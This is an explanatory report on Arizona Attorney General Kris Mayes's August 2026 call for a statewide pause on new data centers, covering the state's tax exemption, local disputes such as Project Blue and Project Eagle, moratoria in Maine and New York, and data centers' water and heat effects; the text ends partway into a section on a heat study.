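# Arizona Attorney General Kris Mayes's call for a statewide pause on new data centers

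## Arizona's data center boom and who regulates it, 2013 to August 2026

On 31 August 2026, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, asked the state legislature and Governor Katie Hobbs to place a moratorium on approvals of new data centers until Arizona has a plan for the industry's growth. Business groups, Hobbs and Republican candidates objected, and in December Mayes promised to help draft a bill. Her request came 13 years after Arizona began giving tax breaks to companies that built data centers, and about a year after the state's first large local fight over a data center.

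### What a data center is, and how many Arizona has

A data center is a building full of computers, called servers, that store data and run online services, including AI. Servers need steady power and constant cooling, and much of the other equipment on the site provides one or the other, such as generators and batteries for power and chillers and fans for cooling. The Arizona Legislature's *Computer data center tax relief; definitions*, the statute behind the state's tax break, defines data centers broadly, covering all or part of any facility "predominantly used to house working servers", whatever its size.

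Data centers vary widely in size. Ryan Gruver, who has worked in a hospital chain's data centers for 20 years, described the range in *What's behind Arizona's data center boom and what comes next* (2026), a report by the Phoenix public radio station KJZZ. An "edge" center may be six pieces of equipment that keep one building online. An enterprise center, which holds the data of a single airline, hospital group or government body, may be as small as two or three houses or as large as an office building. Co-location companies rent server space to other firms. Hyperscale data centers are very large and often draw hundreds of megawatts for one or a few big technology companies. (Deseret News, a Utah newspaper, estimates that one megawatt supplies 200 to 750 homes, depending on the season.) KJZZ puts the minimum for a hyperscale center at 5,000 servers and describes campuses that cover millions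 of square feet and are built in phases. The Arizona dispute is mostly about hyperscale projects.

*Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas*, a Pew Research Center analysis (Seets and Radde, 2026), lists 98 operating and 86 planned data centers in Arizona as of 19 February 2026. Arizona ranked seventh among the states for the total of 184, tenth for operating centers and fifth for planned ones. If developers built all the planned centers, the number would rise by 88 percent in Arizona, compared with 34 percent in the West as a whole.

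Seets and Radde's "planned" category, though, combines sites under construction, proposed sites and land that developers are holding for later, so their analysis has no separate figure for data centers under construction. The closest available figure measures power, and only for metropolitan Phoenix. The Arizona Corporation Commission's *ACC and city leaders take action to manage data center growth* (2025), citing the real estate firm JLL, gives about 1,300 megawatts under construction and 4,154 megawatts planned in mid-2025. That made Phoenix the second-ranked market in North America, behind Northern Virginia.

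Some of the higher counts of operating data centers in Arizona probably include unbuilt sites. Deseret News reported in January 2026 that 146 were operating in the state, nine of them in Tucson. But This Is Tucson, a local news site, had reported a few months earlier that the nine Tucson entries in the Data Center Map database included Project Blue, an unbuilt complex. AZCIR's *Does Arizona rank in top 10 for data centers nationwide?* (2025) gives a count of 164 for December 2025 from the same database, which probably also includes unbuilt sites. Most of these sites are in and around Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, and only about ten are in southern Arizona.

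### Who decides what

No single office in Arizona approves a data center. Developers have to go to different bodies for zoning, electricity and water.

Cities, towns and counties control what can be built on a piece of land, and a developer whose site has the wrong designation must ask for a rezoning. Until recently most of them had no rules specific to data centers, and many still judge the projects under their general codes, according to *Data Centers in the Desert* (2026), a survey by the law firm Holland & Hart. Marana, a town next to Tucson, wrote an ordinance for hyperscale projects in December 2024 that requires public hearings and proof of adequate power and water. Mohave County, in the northwest, began requiring special permits a year later, but only outside city limits, because the cities there do their own zoning. Tucson's rules, which took effect on 4 September 2026, require a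 sound study, larger setbacks from homes, disclosure of the energy mix and a final decision by the mayor and council.

The Arizona Corporation Commission sets the rates that investor-owned utilities, such as Arizona Public Service and Tucson Electric Power, may charge. The state constitution created the Commission, and voters elect its five members, all Republicans, statewide. The governor does not oversee utilities. The Commission sets rates through rate cases, the formal proceedings in which a utility asks to change what its customers pay. It also approves energy supply agreements, which are contracts that set the price and terms for one large customer. In a September 2025 statement, the Commission said it was considering new rate structures and a separate customer class for data centers, so that the companies would pay for the power plants and lines they need. The statement also called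 Arizona "a prime destination" for the industry, so the Commission was at that point considering how to bill data centers rather than whether to limit their number.

A statewide tax break or moratorium normally requires the legislature to pass a bill and the governor to sign it. Republicans control the legislature and Hobbs is a Democrat, so either side can block the other. Few bills dealt with data centers until recently. *Arizona's data center moratorium is only the beginning* (Cavero, 2026), a commentary by a Democratic state representative, recalls her failed attempt in 2025 to shorten the tax break and send part of the later revenue to water projects. In 2026, lawmakers introduced roughly a dozen proposals on the industry.

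The attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, enforces state law in court and can ask to join a rate case as a party, as Mayes did in September 2025 when Tucson Electric Power sought an increase of nearly 14 percent. The office has no vote on zoning, rates or legislation, so an attorney general who wants to stop data center approvals across the state has to persuade the people who do.

Mayes, a former newspaper reporter from Prescott, was a Republican when Governor Janet Napolitano, a Democrat, appointed her to the Corporation Commission in October 2003. She served until the end of 2010 and chaired the commission for her last two years. She became a Democrat in 2019 and was elected attorney general in 2022 by 280 votes out of about 2.5 million.

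### The tax exemption and its pause

Arizona recruited data centers. Russell Smoldon, now a lobbyist for utilities and data centers, was working for Salt River Project, a Phoenix-area utility, when this began. He told KJZZ that the utility had been adding substations and high-voltage lines for a population boom when the Great Recession struck and its customer base shrank. It had to sell the spare power or raise prices steeply for everyone else, he said, and data centers were promising buyers. An industry analyst in The Water Desk's *Data centers a small, but growing factor in Arizona's water budget* lists the state's other attractions as relatively cheap land, low power rates, tax incentives and the computing needs of the five million people in the Phoenix area.

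The legislature created those incentives in 2013, when it passed House Bill 2009 in a special session, according to the Arizona Commerce Authority's *Notice of Rule Making*. The Authority, the state's economic development agency, runs the program. A data center certified by the Authority pays no state, county or local sales tax on equipment, and no use tax, the matching tax on goods bought elsewhere. Equipment includes servers, software, generators, cooling towers, cabling and security systems.

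To qualify, according to the Arizona Commerce Authority's *Computer Data Center Program*, the owner, operator and larger tenants must together invest at least $50 million within five years if the site is in Maricopa County (Phoenix) or Pima County (Tucson), or $25 million elsewhere. The statute sets no minimum number of jobs. The exemption lasts ten years, or twenty for a "sustainable redevelopment project". Despite its name, this category also includes new buildings that cost at least $200 million and earn a green-building certification. The Authority has 60 days to rule on an application, and if it misses the deadline, the applicant receives the exemption certificate automatically.

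In 2016 lawmakers extended the program to rented and leased equipment and to software, according to Area Development's *Credit & Incentive Trends in Landing a Data Center*, which gives the program's closing date as the end of 2023. Lawmakers later gave developers until the end of 2033 to apply.

The Commerce Authority told KJZZ that the exemption had benefited 83 developments by the summer of 2026. Arizona Globe's *Kavanagh Defends Data Center Tax-Break Freeze in Budget Deal* (2026) cites critics who put the exemption's cost at "tens of millions of dollars annually", and other public estimates were little more precise.

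Hobbs turned against the tax exemption within a few months. In September 2025 she created an energy task force, and one of the goals she gave it was to "facilitate data center and other large load customer growth". At the news conference she deflected questions about whether data centers make sense in a desert. In her State of the State address on 12 January 2026, she said that she no longer supported the exemption because of the strain on local resources, and she then asked the legislature to repeal it outright.

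Republican leaders announced a budget deal on 9 June 2026 that included a three-year halt to new data center tax exemptions. Axios' *Bipartisan budget includes Trump tax cuts and data center subsidy moratorium* (2026) describes the deal as a trade in which Democrats won the halt and Republicans won $1.45 billion in state tax cuts that copy President Trump's federal ones. Arizona Capitol Times' *Hobbs signs $18.3 billion bipartisan budget* (2026) ranks the halt as the Democrats' biggest gain in the package. According to KPMG's *This Week in State Tax (TWIST)* (2026), House Bill 4168 bars the Commerce Authority from taking new applications from 1 July 2026 through 30 June 2029, but data centers that already have certificates keep them. The program reopens after that unless lawmakers change the law again.

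The Arizona Technology Council, an industry group, noted when explaining the budget that the tax-break pause does not stop anyone from building. John Kavanagh, a Republican state senator, defended the pause while praising data centers as "great for economic development and national security". According to Bloomberg Government's *Arizona Weighs Data Center Tax Break Pause* (2026), the pause would still be the most restrictive step any state had yet taken toward the industry. Axios' *Arizona emerges as test case for AI's energy and water crunch* reported that Maren Mahoney, who directs Hobbs's resiliency office, said the three years gave the state "a little breathing room" to decide whether some kinds of data center still deserve help. Cavero welcomed the measure but warned that "a pause without a plan is just a delay."

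In the two weeks before the pause began, the Commerce Authority received 113 applications, only ten fewer than the total it had received since 2013. Because they were filed before the deadline, those projects could still qualify for the exemption. The Authority said that most came from facilities that it had already approved or that were expanding, though some may be new. Under the statute as it stood, an applicant could choose a starting date up to five years after filing, and the exemption then runs for ten or twenty full calendar years. A certificate from June 2026 could therefore still be reducing its holder's taxes in 2041, or in 2051 for a project with the longer term.

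Budget negotiators expected the pause to save $57 million through 2029, or about $19 million a year. That estimate covers only the new exemptions the state would not grant, and it was circulating by 10 June, before most of the late rush of applications could have arrived. If the Authority certifies many of those applications, the state will probably save less.

### Project Blue and the first refusals

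The argument over data centers reached southern Arizona with Project Blue, a $3.6 billion complex that the developer Beale Infrastructure proposed for 290 acres near the Pima County Fairgrounds, outside Tucson. Some county officials knew of the project by 2023, when a county memo named Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, as the company that would use the buildings. The public debate started only in the summer of 2025.

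Most data center developers apply under nondisclosure agreements, KJZZ reports. Andrea Clinton of the Arizona Data Center Foundation, whose job is to improve the industry's relations with residents, told the station that the agreements are meant to keep competitors from following a company to a good location, not to hide how much water and power it will need. That may well be the motive, but it does little to help residents who want to know about water and power use. Clinton concedes that the industry has been slow to answer such concerns.

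The Pima County Board of Supervisors approved the sale and rezoning of the land. The original plan also required the City of Tucson to annex the site and provide water. At full size, the complex would have used more than 1,910 acre-feet (about 622 million gallons) a year. It would have used drinking water for at least two years while the developer built an 18-mile pipeline for reclaimed water. In August 2025, the Tucson City Council voted unanimously to drop the annexation, mainly because of water.

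The council controlled only annexation and city water, so Beale redesigned the project to need neither. The site stayed outside the city, where the county's approvals still held. The company switched to air cooling, which generally uses less water but more electricity. Beale and Tucson Electric Power asked the Corporation Commission to let the utility serve the site, at first for a smaller data center. Mayes later challenged the power contract. The first phase called for 286 megawatts. Deseret News equates that with more than 200,000 homes, using the high end of its own range; the low end would give about 57,000.

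In January 2026 a residents' group, the No Desert Data Center Coalition, sued Pima County over the land sale and the rezoning. It accused the county of hiding the project behind a "bodyguard of lies", including phony "potential" plans for the land. Construction went ahead anyway. *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply* (Kunichoff, 2026) describes a site cleared of desert brush by the fall of 2026, with wells drilled and a first phase that Beale said could be complete by the end of 2028. The owner of the wells has state permits to pump 96 acre-feet of groundwater a year, about 5 percent of the water the original design would have used. The council's refusal, or the publicity around it, therefore seems to have changed the project without stopping it.

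The industry's second early setback came in Chandler, a Republican-leaning suburb of Phoenix that had long welcomed data centers. In December 2025 the city refused a rezoning for a $2.5 billion data center, although Kyrsten Sinema, a former U.S. senator who now leads a coalition of AI companies, had lobbied for it in person. Sinema had told the city's planning commission that federal law would soon override local zoning and that Chandler should set its own terms while it could. In January 2026 Marana approved a rezoning for a second Beale project, and opponents then tried to put the decision to a referendum.

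Axios' *Arizona one of the top states for data centers* reported that by the spring Danny Seiden, who heads the Arizona Chamber of Commerce, was seeing a slowdown in data center development. He attributed it to longer deliberation over energy use and especially to local opposition. Near Eloy, between Phoenix and Tucson, protests led the developer of La Osa, which would have been the largest data center proposed in the state, to cut its plan for 59 server buildings by 80 percent. Smoldon also expected a slowdown, but said it would take time to show because the buildings already under way take so long to finish.

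## What Mayes asked for on 31 August 2026

### The wording of the request

In her office's press release *Attorney General Mayes Calls for Statewide Pause on Data Centers*, Mayes asked the state to temporarily stop approving and building new data centers, "particularly hyperscale AI projects". She asked lawmakers and Hobbs for a law against further approvals "until Arizona develops a plan to manage the industry's growth". Her main reasons were rising electricity bills and a federal cut of almost 30 percent in Arizona's water from the Colorado River. She added that air-cooled data centers can heat nearby neighborhoods, and that opposition was especially intense where developers had not properly consulted residents or were building power plants near homes.

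Construction comes up only in that opening call. The law she wanted and both of her direct quotations about a pause concern approvals. A pause on approvals would let developers who already have permission keep building, while a pause on construction could halt work at a site such as Project Blue.

The word "particularly" also caused some confusion. Mayes singled out hyperscale AI projects but did not limit the pause to them. *Kris Mayes calls for no new AI data centers* (MacDonald-Evoy, 2026) described the pause as aimed specifically at AI data centers. The Copper Courier's *AG Mayes calls for data center halt* came closer to what she wrote, describing a halt on new data centers in general.

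Mayes could not order any of this herself. A pause required an act of the legislature, which was not due back until January, according to ABC15's *Arizona AG calls for statewide pause on new data centers*. MacDonald-Evoy expected it to be hard to pass there. Republican leaders in the state House had spent the past few years promoting legislation to help meet data centers' demand for power, partly by limiting county regulation and allowing small nuclear reactors on the same sites, but Hobbs vetoed it.

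Mayes later described the limits of her office. *At Cochise town hall, Mayes says she'll help write a bill* (De Leon, 2026) reports that on 3 December she agreed with a resident of Cochise County, where SpaceX wants to build a data center, that counties rather than the state decide what gets built where. She said her office enforces the state's environmental, air quality and nuisance laws, but she did not claim more power than the chairman of the county board, "especially on the front end".

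### What she left open

Mayes wanted the pause to last until the state had a plan, but she set no deadline for the plan and did not say who should write it or what it had to contain. The Republican legislature and Democratic governor could take years to agree on one.

She set no minimum size either. Arizona's tax-break statute defines data centers so broadly that a bill that used its definition without a size threshold could block a hospital group's server building as well as a campus that draws hundreds of megawatts. Her emphasis on hyperscale projects suggests she did not want that, but a law would need to specify a minimum size.

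It is also unclear which approvals she meant. A single project may need separate approvals for zoning, power and water. If a law stopped only rezonings, a developer with land already zoned for data centers could still proceed.

Mayes wrote of "new" data centers but did not say whether a partly approved project counts as new, such as one that has zoning but no building permit, or a signed agreement with a city but no final vote. This is the hardest omission to repair. Arizona had dozens of planned data centers at the time, including one in the Phoenix suburb of Glendale that illustrates why the definition matters.

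### The Glendale project

Project Eagle, formerly called Project Baccara, is a plan for three data centers of about 330,000 square feet each and an on-site power plant. AZBEX, a construction news service, puts its cost at $36 billion and names the developers as Takanock and Montera Infrastructure. An earlier version had two larger buildings. The neighboring city of Surprise said that 700 megawatts of gas generators would power the project, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *New data center planned for Glendale spark concerns among residents*. That is more than twice the power planned for the first phase of Project Blue.

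The 160-acre site lay outside Glendale's limits, and the city had spent months preparing to annex it. The council approved a development agreement with the landowner on 28 April (City of Glendale, 2026). On 25 August, six days before Mayes's announcement, the council held a workshop on the annexation. Councilmember Lauren Tolmachoff said there that the developer already held building rights from the county, so the project would be built whether or not Glendale annexed the land. Another member, Lupe Conchas, opposed the project but acknowledged that the city stood to gain financially. AZBEX reports that annexation is expected to bring the city $14.4 million a year.

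ABC15 reported that a pause could stop the project "in its tracks", and April Butler, a neighbor who had campaigned against it, told the station she felt "a lot of relief". Her relief was probably premature. If Tolmachoff was right about the county rights, a law against new approvals might have stopped Glendale from annexing and rezoning the site, but not the developer from building on it. The city would then have lost the revenue and much of its say over the project, and Butler would still have had the data center nearby. A law against construction would have stopped the buildings, but it would also have interfered with the owner's existing rights, and Arizona law may entitle owners to compensation for that.

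Glendale acted before the legislature could. In October the city's planning commission voted down a motion to deny the rezoning, then recommended approval with 11 conditions drawn up by city staff (Williams, 2026, *Glendale Planning Commission recommends approval of Project Eagle data center*). The city council approved the annexation and the rezoning later that month (Williams, 2026, *Glendale City Council approves Project Eagle data center, natural gas power facility*). Neighbors had objected over pollution (Christiansen, 2026, *Glendale approves 160-acre data center annexation amid neighbor concerns*).

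A pause on approvals, if passed in 2027, would therefore affect Project Eagle only if it covered permits that the developers still lacked. Nothing suggests that Mayes's announcement hurried Glendale, since the city had signed its agreement in April. But discussing a pause for months before anyone can enact it gives other developers a reason to file early. The same thing had just happened in Arizona with June's late rush for tax exemptions.

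### "Gold rush": the Tucson Agenda interview

Mayes told the Tucson Agenda, a local newsletter, that day that most Arizonans were worried about "this data center gold rush" and its effect on the state's long-term health and prosperity (Ferguson, 2026, *A golden goose and a gold rush*). President Trump, by contrast, called data centers a "golden goose" that same day and predicted that communities that opposed them would "end up being backwards and poor".

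She also gave the pause a more specific purpose than she had in the press release. It would give Hobbs and the legislature time to work out a single set of rules for the whole state. Tucson had recently passed its own rules, and Pima County was about to write some. Project Blue shows a reason for statewide rules, since it went ahead under county approvals after Tucson refused to annex the site. Uniform rules would give developers less reason to switch jurisdictions, though they could also override a city or county that wanted stricter ones.

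Mayes also acknowledged that there was a place for data centers, "but it's not in a desert that is already facing a potential water crisis". Taken literally, that rules out most of the places where developers want to build in Arizona. It is hard to reconcile with a pause that ends once the state has a plan to manage growth, because there would be little growth to manage.

By December she sounded more open. "I'm not flatly opposed to data centers," she told a supporter of the SpaceX project at the Cochise County town hall, where she also promised help drafting a moratorium bill. The two remarks could both be true, because someone can accept data centers in general and still want them kept out of Arizona. But De Leon also reports that she wanted SpaceX's promises in a binding agreement and thought residents should get to vote on such proposals. Those demands make sense only if some projects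 can go ahead, so her December position fits the press release better than the interview. Lawmakers who might accept a pause as a route to regulation, but not as a first step toward a ban, have some reason to ask which she intends.

### How Maine and New York wrote theirs

Lawmakers elsewhere have had to specify the terms that Mayes left out. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that moratorium proposals in at least a dozen states had made little progress. Maine's nearly became law, and New York's governor imposed a moratorium by executive order.

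Under the Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307*, no town or state agency could accept an application or issue a permit for a data center with a load of 20 megawatts or more until 1 November 2027, about 18 months after the bill passed. By the Deseret News range, 20 megawatts would supply between 4,000 and 15,000 homes. With a limit set in megawatts, officials don't have to decide what counts as an "AI project", as they would under Mayes's wording.

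For the plan, the amendment called for a council of state officials, utilities, and environmental, labor and tribal representatives to hold at least five meetings, take public comment on its draft findings and report by 1 February 2027. Legislators would then have nine months to act on the report before the pause ended, and it would end even if they did nothing.

Maine faced the same difficulty that Glendale poses for Arizona. A rival version of the bill, the Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "B" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307*, would have let developers apply to the state's utility regulator for an exemption. Applicants would have had to show that they already controlled the site and had either a binding grid connection agreement or the utility's written confirmation of available power. They would also have had to show that they could finance the project and would pay for any grid upgrades,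 and that the data center would not materially raise other customers' costs or harm local water supplies. The bill that reached Governor Janet Mills in April 2026 had no such exemption.

Mills vetoed it on 24 April because of one project, a $550 million data center at a closed paper mill in the town of Jay. In her veto letter (Office of the Governor of Maine, 2026), she called a moratorium "appropriate" and wrote that she would have signed the bill if it had exempted Jay. The developers had a contract and several permits, and town and county officials supported them. It is uncertain whether the project would have passed all the tests in the rival amendment, but it had at least some of the local commitments and existing infrastructure they required.

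Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reported that the bill's supporters were well short of the two-thirds they needed to override Mills's veto. LegiScan's *ME LD307* lists the bill as vetoed, with no action after 29 April. Mills said she would set up a study council by executive order instead. According to the Office of the Governor of Maine's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, she also signed a bill that excludes data centers from the state's business tax incentives. Maine ended up roughly where Arizona stood after its June budget, with less public money for data centers and no pause on building them.

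New York's pause is in force, but it covers less than the one Mayes requested. Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on 14 July 2026. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) reported that it took effect immediately, which left developers little time to apply first. The order suspends state environmental permits for up to a year for new or expanded data centers that can draw at least 50 megawatts. MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* reports that the pause does not apply to projects whose permit applications the state had already deemed complete. Facilities used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research are also exempt.

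During New York's pause, state officials are to write a general environmental impact statement that sets common standards for the industry. They must also hold a technical conference on connecting data centers to the grid by 31 December 2026 and publish a white paper with proposals by 12 February 2027. The impact statement has no deadline, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026), so the pause could end before the standards are ready. Mayes's pause, by contrast, would last until a plan is in place, so it could continue indefinitely.

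New York legislators had wanted more, and in June they passed a bill with a one-year moratorium on permits for data centers with a peak load above 20 megawatts, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*. Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*, reported on 2 December that the bill had not yet reached Hochul.

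Maine's bill is a closer model for what Mayes wants than Hochul's order in New York. Hochul's order does not affect local permits, so the same order in Arizona would still have let Glendale annex and rezone the Project Eagle site. Maine's bill bound towns as well as state agencies. A pause in Arizona would have to do the same, because cities and counties there make the main decisions about land. But binding towns also brought the Maine bill into conflict with a town that wanted its data center, and Glendale's council has now voted for a data center too.

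## Her first reason: water, and the heat from cooling

Mayes's warnings about water and about heat are related, because a data center that saves water on cooling usually releases more hot air.

### Evaporative, air and closed-loop cooling

Almost all the electricity a server uses becomes heat, which a cooling system has to carry out of the building.

Evaporative cooling uses water, which absorbs heat as it turns to vapor. Fans cool warm air by drawing it through wet pads or a tower of falling water. This takes relatively little electricity, but the operator has to keep replacing the water lost as vapor. In *Arizona Gov. Hobbs wants to build more energy sources, cut state use*, Fischer cites estimates from the Environmental and Energy Study Institute, a Washington nonprofit, of up to 110 million gallons a year for a medium-sized center and 1.8 billion for a larger one.

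Air cooling uses chillers, which work much like home air conditioners and blow the heat outdoors, usually from the roof. They need little or no water but more electricity, which also ends up as heat.

A closed-loop system recirculates the same water or coolant past the chips, so very little escapes. But the loop only moves heat from the chips to other equipment on the site, which must then release it by evaporating water or blowing out hot air. Google's data center east of Phoenix combines a closed loop for the chips with air-based chillers for the building, according to Axios. Residents can therefore learn little about how much water a project will use from the term "closed-loop" alone.

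Arizona developers are moving away from evaporation. Kevin Thompson, a member of the Corporation Commission, said at an Axios event that many data centers in the state, and perhaps all, were switching to methods that use less water. Ben Townsend, a Google executive, said other companies were still choosing evaporative cooling in Arizona. (Thompson pointed out that Google had originally proposed it too.)

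William Beard of the Goldwater Institute, a free-market think tank in Phoenix, makes the industry's case more strongly. He told Deseret News that recirculating systems lose less than 1 percent of their water and that water is "kind of more in the rearview mirror" as a reason to accept or reject a project. Priya Sundareshan, the Democratic leader in the state Senate, replied that air cooling takes more energy and that power plants also use water.

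Both have a point. The servers need electricity however they are cooled, so switching to air adds only the extra power for the chillers, and the water needed to generate that power depends on its source. Coal and nuclear plants and many gas plants evaporate water to cool their steam, while solar panels and wind turbines need hardly any. An air-cooled center saves nearly all the water that evaporation would have used if it runs on solar power, and less if it runs on a water-cooled gas plant.

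However, generating electricity for the servers also uses a lot of water, regardless of how they are cooled. *Water Behind the Watts* (Maven's Notebook, 2026) reports that Ceres, a nonprofit that advises investors on environmental risks, studied seven states including Arizona and concluded that generating power for data centers affects water more than cooling them does. ESG Dive cites a forecast by Bluefield Research, a water market research firm, that power generation could account for 72 percent of data centers' water use by the end of the decade.

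Arizona has poor records for checking such estimates. Trout Unlimited's *AZ fossil fuel water report* (2024) found that only 16 of the state's 57 utility power plants had reported 2022 water data to federal statisticians. One of them, the Agua Fria gas plant, withdrew 342 million gallons that year, or about 1,050 acre-feet. Figures from the Energy and Policy Institute, a utility watchdog, imply only about 110 acre-feet a year for another plant, Coolidge. Neither Google nor Microsoft would tell Latitude Media whether it tracks the water used to generate its electricity.

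### What the Interior Department cut

On 21 August 2026, ten days before Mayes called for a pause, the Interior Department set the rules for sharing the Colorado River in 2027 and 2028. Lake Powell and Lake Mead, the river's main reservoirs, together held less water than at any time since Powell began filling in 1963, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026). Arizona, California and Nevada must together take 1.25 million acre-feet less in each year. Arizona's share of the cut is 760,000 acre-feet if the three states carry out their agreement on dividing it, according to *Arizona Faces 760K-Acre-Foot Colorado River Cut under New Federal Guidelines*. Arizona's legislature had not yet approved that agreement when Axios published *Feds announce Colorado River cuts for Arizona* (2026).

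Mayes's "almost 30 percent" is a share of Arizona's full Colorado River allocation of 2.8 million acre-feet a year. ABC15's *Arizona's Colorado River water cuts to increase by 48%* (2026) gives a more exact 27 percent but calls it a share of the state's "total supply". That makes the loss sound larger than it is, because Arizona also has groundwater, reclaimed water and in-state rivers.

Much of the cut was also already in effect. Arizona was going without 18 percent of its allocation in 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Arizona, Nevada and Mexico will again get less Colorado River water*. ABC15's 48 percent figure is the increase over that existing cut, so the new loss is about 250,000 acre-feet a year, or roughly 11 percent of the river water Arizona receives now. The three states also promised to leave another 700,000 acre-feet in storage over the two years, and Arizona will have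 to contribute part of that.

Most of the loss falls on the Central Arizona Project, a 336-mile canal system that carries river water to the Phoenix and Tucson areas, because by law its rights rank below those of older users. Among the canal's customers, nontribal farms rank below cities, and most of their deliveries ended in 2022, according to the San Juan Daily Star. That leaves the cities more exposed to cuts. In *Colorado River's New Plan Buys Arizona Time, but It's Not a Solution*, AMWUA, an association of Phoenix-area cities, expected the canal's city and industrial contracts to lose 20 percent. Most of Arizona's data centers are in these cities.

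Residents may notice little before 2029. In FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona faces 30% Colorado River water cut in new federal plan*, water attorney Cynthia Campbell said that "for the average customer, life won't change" because the cities had planned for a shortage of this size. The City of Phoenix also said it was prepared, though it wants federal money to offset the rising cost of water.

After 2028 the cuts could be much deeper. The Packer's *U.S. Imposes Deep Colorado River Water Cuts to California, Nevada and Arizona* reported that reductions for the three states could nearly double, and AMWUA concluded from the federal modeling that the canal would probably lose at least 40 percent of its water over the next decade. A data center that opens in 2028 will still need cooling and power in the late 2030s, so the later cuts are a better reason for caution than the one Mayes cited.

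### Where the 450 percent comes from

Mayes warned that water demand related to data centers in greater Phoenix could rise by more than 450 percent if developers build every planned project. She credited "one 2025 analysis," which is almost certainly *Drained by Data*, a Ceres study of the Phoenix area. Phoenix New Times' *Phoenix data center water use could jump 900% in 6 years* gives the study's estimates for cooling and for power generation, which together rise by 454 percent.

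| Annual water use | Ceres's baseline | If all planned centers open | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling | 385 million gallons (1,200 acre-feet) | 3.7 billion gallons (11,400 acre-feet) | about 860% |
| Power generation | 2.9 billion gallons (8,900 acre-feet) | 14.5 billion gallons (44,500 acre-feet) | 400% |
| Total | 3.3 billion gallons (10,100 acre-feet) | 18.2 billion gallons (55,900 acre-feet) | about 454% |

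The percentage is so large partly because the baseline is small. Farms in the Phoenix area use about 580,000 acre-feet a year, and even Ceres's highest total is less than a tenth of that. It is also about 7 percent of the cut to Arizona's river supply. Cooling alone would use 11,400 acre-feet a year, which is 2 percent of what the farms use and nearly 4 percent of the river water that reaches taps in central Arizona. *Colorado River Shortage*, an explainer that draws on work by Arizona State University's Kyl Center for Water Policy, puts that tap water at a little over 300,000 acre-feet a year.

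Ceres's baseline may also be too low. Amber Walsh, an analyst at Bluefield Research, estimated that data centers across Arizona took about 10,200 acre-feet from local water systems in 2025, according to *Data centers guzzle Arizona's water and power. We calculated how much*. That is more than eight times Ceres's figure for cooling in the Phoenix area. Walsh's estimate covers the whole state, but most of Arizona's data centers are around Phoenix, so the larger area explains little of the difference. If she is right, the percentage increase will be smaller. She said the companies' lack of transparency made it hard to draw conclusions.

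Ceres assumed that all 124 data centers in its study, built and planned, would be running within about six years. That was always unlikely, and the setbacks in Chandler and at La Osa make it even less likely.

Sarah Porter, who directs the Kyl Center, also told Phoenix New Times that Arizona's utilities need less and less water per unit of power as they add renewable energy, and that Ceres had not explained why it left this out of its projection. A Ceres spokesperson replied that the report acknowledges gains in efficiency, but that savings at one company may not be enough when many draw on the same water source.

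Porter also found a mistake in Ceres's announcement, which Ethical Marketing News reprinted as *Water impacts from data centers may expose companies to more risk*. The announcement said the water projected for power generation would supply the city of Scottsdale for more than two years, but Ceres had based Scottsdale's use on a national household average. Porter said the city actually delivers 32.5 billion gallons a year, over four times as much as Ceres assumed. At that rate, the same water would last Scottsdale about five months.

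### Project Blue in proportion

Project Blue's original water demand of 1,910 acre-feet a year sounds far larger when stated as 622 million gallons (an acre-foot is 325,851 gallons). Porter complains that people quote industrial water use in gallons to frighten the public.

An acre-foot of water supplies about three Arizona homes for a year, according to *Arizona to bear the brunt of Colorado River cuts for two years* (Sievers, 2026). Project Blue would have used as much water as 5,700 homes. That is about 0.3 percent of what Phoenix-area farms use, and a quarter of 1 percent of the cut to Arizona's Colorado River supply.

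The Energy and Policy Institute uses a lower estimate of 870 acre-feet for Project Blue, enough for about 2,600 homes. The redesigned, air-cooled version has permits for 96 acre-feet of groundwater, enough for about 290. None of these comparisons includes the water used to generate the project's electricity, which the redesign probably increased.

On-site water use is therefore a weak reason to stop every new data center in the state. Farming accounts for about 60 percent of the water consumed in the Lower Basin, the part of the river system that includes Arizona, California and Nevada, according to Coyote Gulch (2026). Modest savings on farms would outweigh anything a pause could save on cooling. The water used by power plants is a better argument for a statewide pause, since data centers anywhere in Arizona add to electricity demand. But a pause is a blunt response, and the state could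 instead require data centers to report the water used to generate their electricity, or to buy power from sources that use little water.

### Local supplies and the La Paz dispute

One large customer matters much more to a single water system. For Tucson, the amount of water used by 5,700 homes would have been a lot to supply to one site.

Peak demand is a problem as well as the annual total. Evaporative systems use the most water on the hottest days, when residents do too. A city has to build pipes and treatment plants large enough for those days, even if they have spare capacity the rest of the year. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) estimates the value of the new water capacity that U.S. data centers will need at around $10 billion, or as much as $58 billion if growth is high. The strain would be concentrated in the communities that host them. The paper recommends, among other measures,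 public reporting of peak water use, which is more useful to a city engineer than an annual figure.

The Phoenix area has had strict groundwater rules since 1980, and Porter told Axios that Arizona's planning rules had helped the state manage data centers better than some others. But she cautioned that rural areas often have fewer protections. A data center that a city could supply fairly easily may be a serious burden where everyone depends on the same lightly regulated aquifer.

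Mayes's own rural example was La Paz County, on the California border. The Arizona Attorney General's Office quotes her as saying that "Wall Street firms" want to ship groundwater from La Paz to Phoenix to support growth there, against the wishes of the county's residents and leaders. Arizona generally prohibits moving groundwater from rural basins to its big cities, but a 1991 law exempted a few basins in the west of the state, including some in La Paz County. Investors who buy farmland above those basins can hope to sell the water to fast-growing suburbs.

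La Paz residents have good reason to worry about losing water that their farms and towns depend on, but the dispute is only loosely connected to data centers. Mayes herself blamed the growth of the Phoenix area in general, and new houses need water too. A pause would remove one source of demand and leave the exceptions in place. If the aim is to keep the water in La Paz County, the legislature would do better to change the 1991 law.

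### The heat study

Mayes also cited an Arizona State University study to argue that air-cooled data centers can warm nearby areas by as much as four degrees Fahrenheit. The figure is accurate, but it is the highest reading in a small study.

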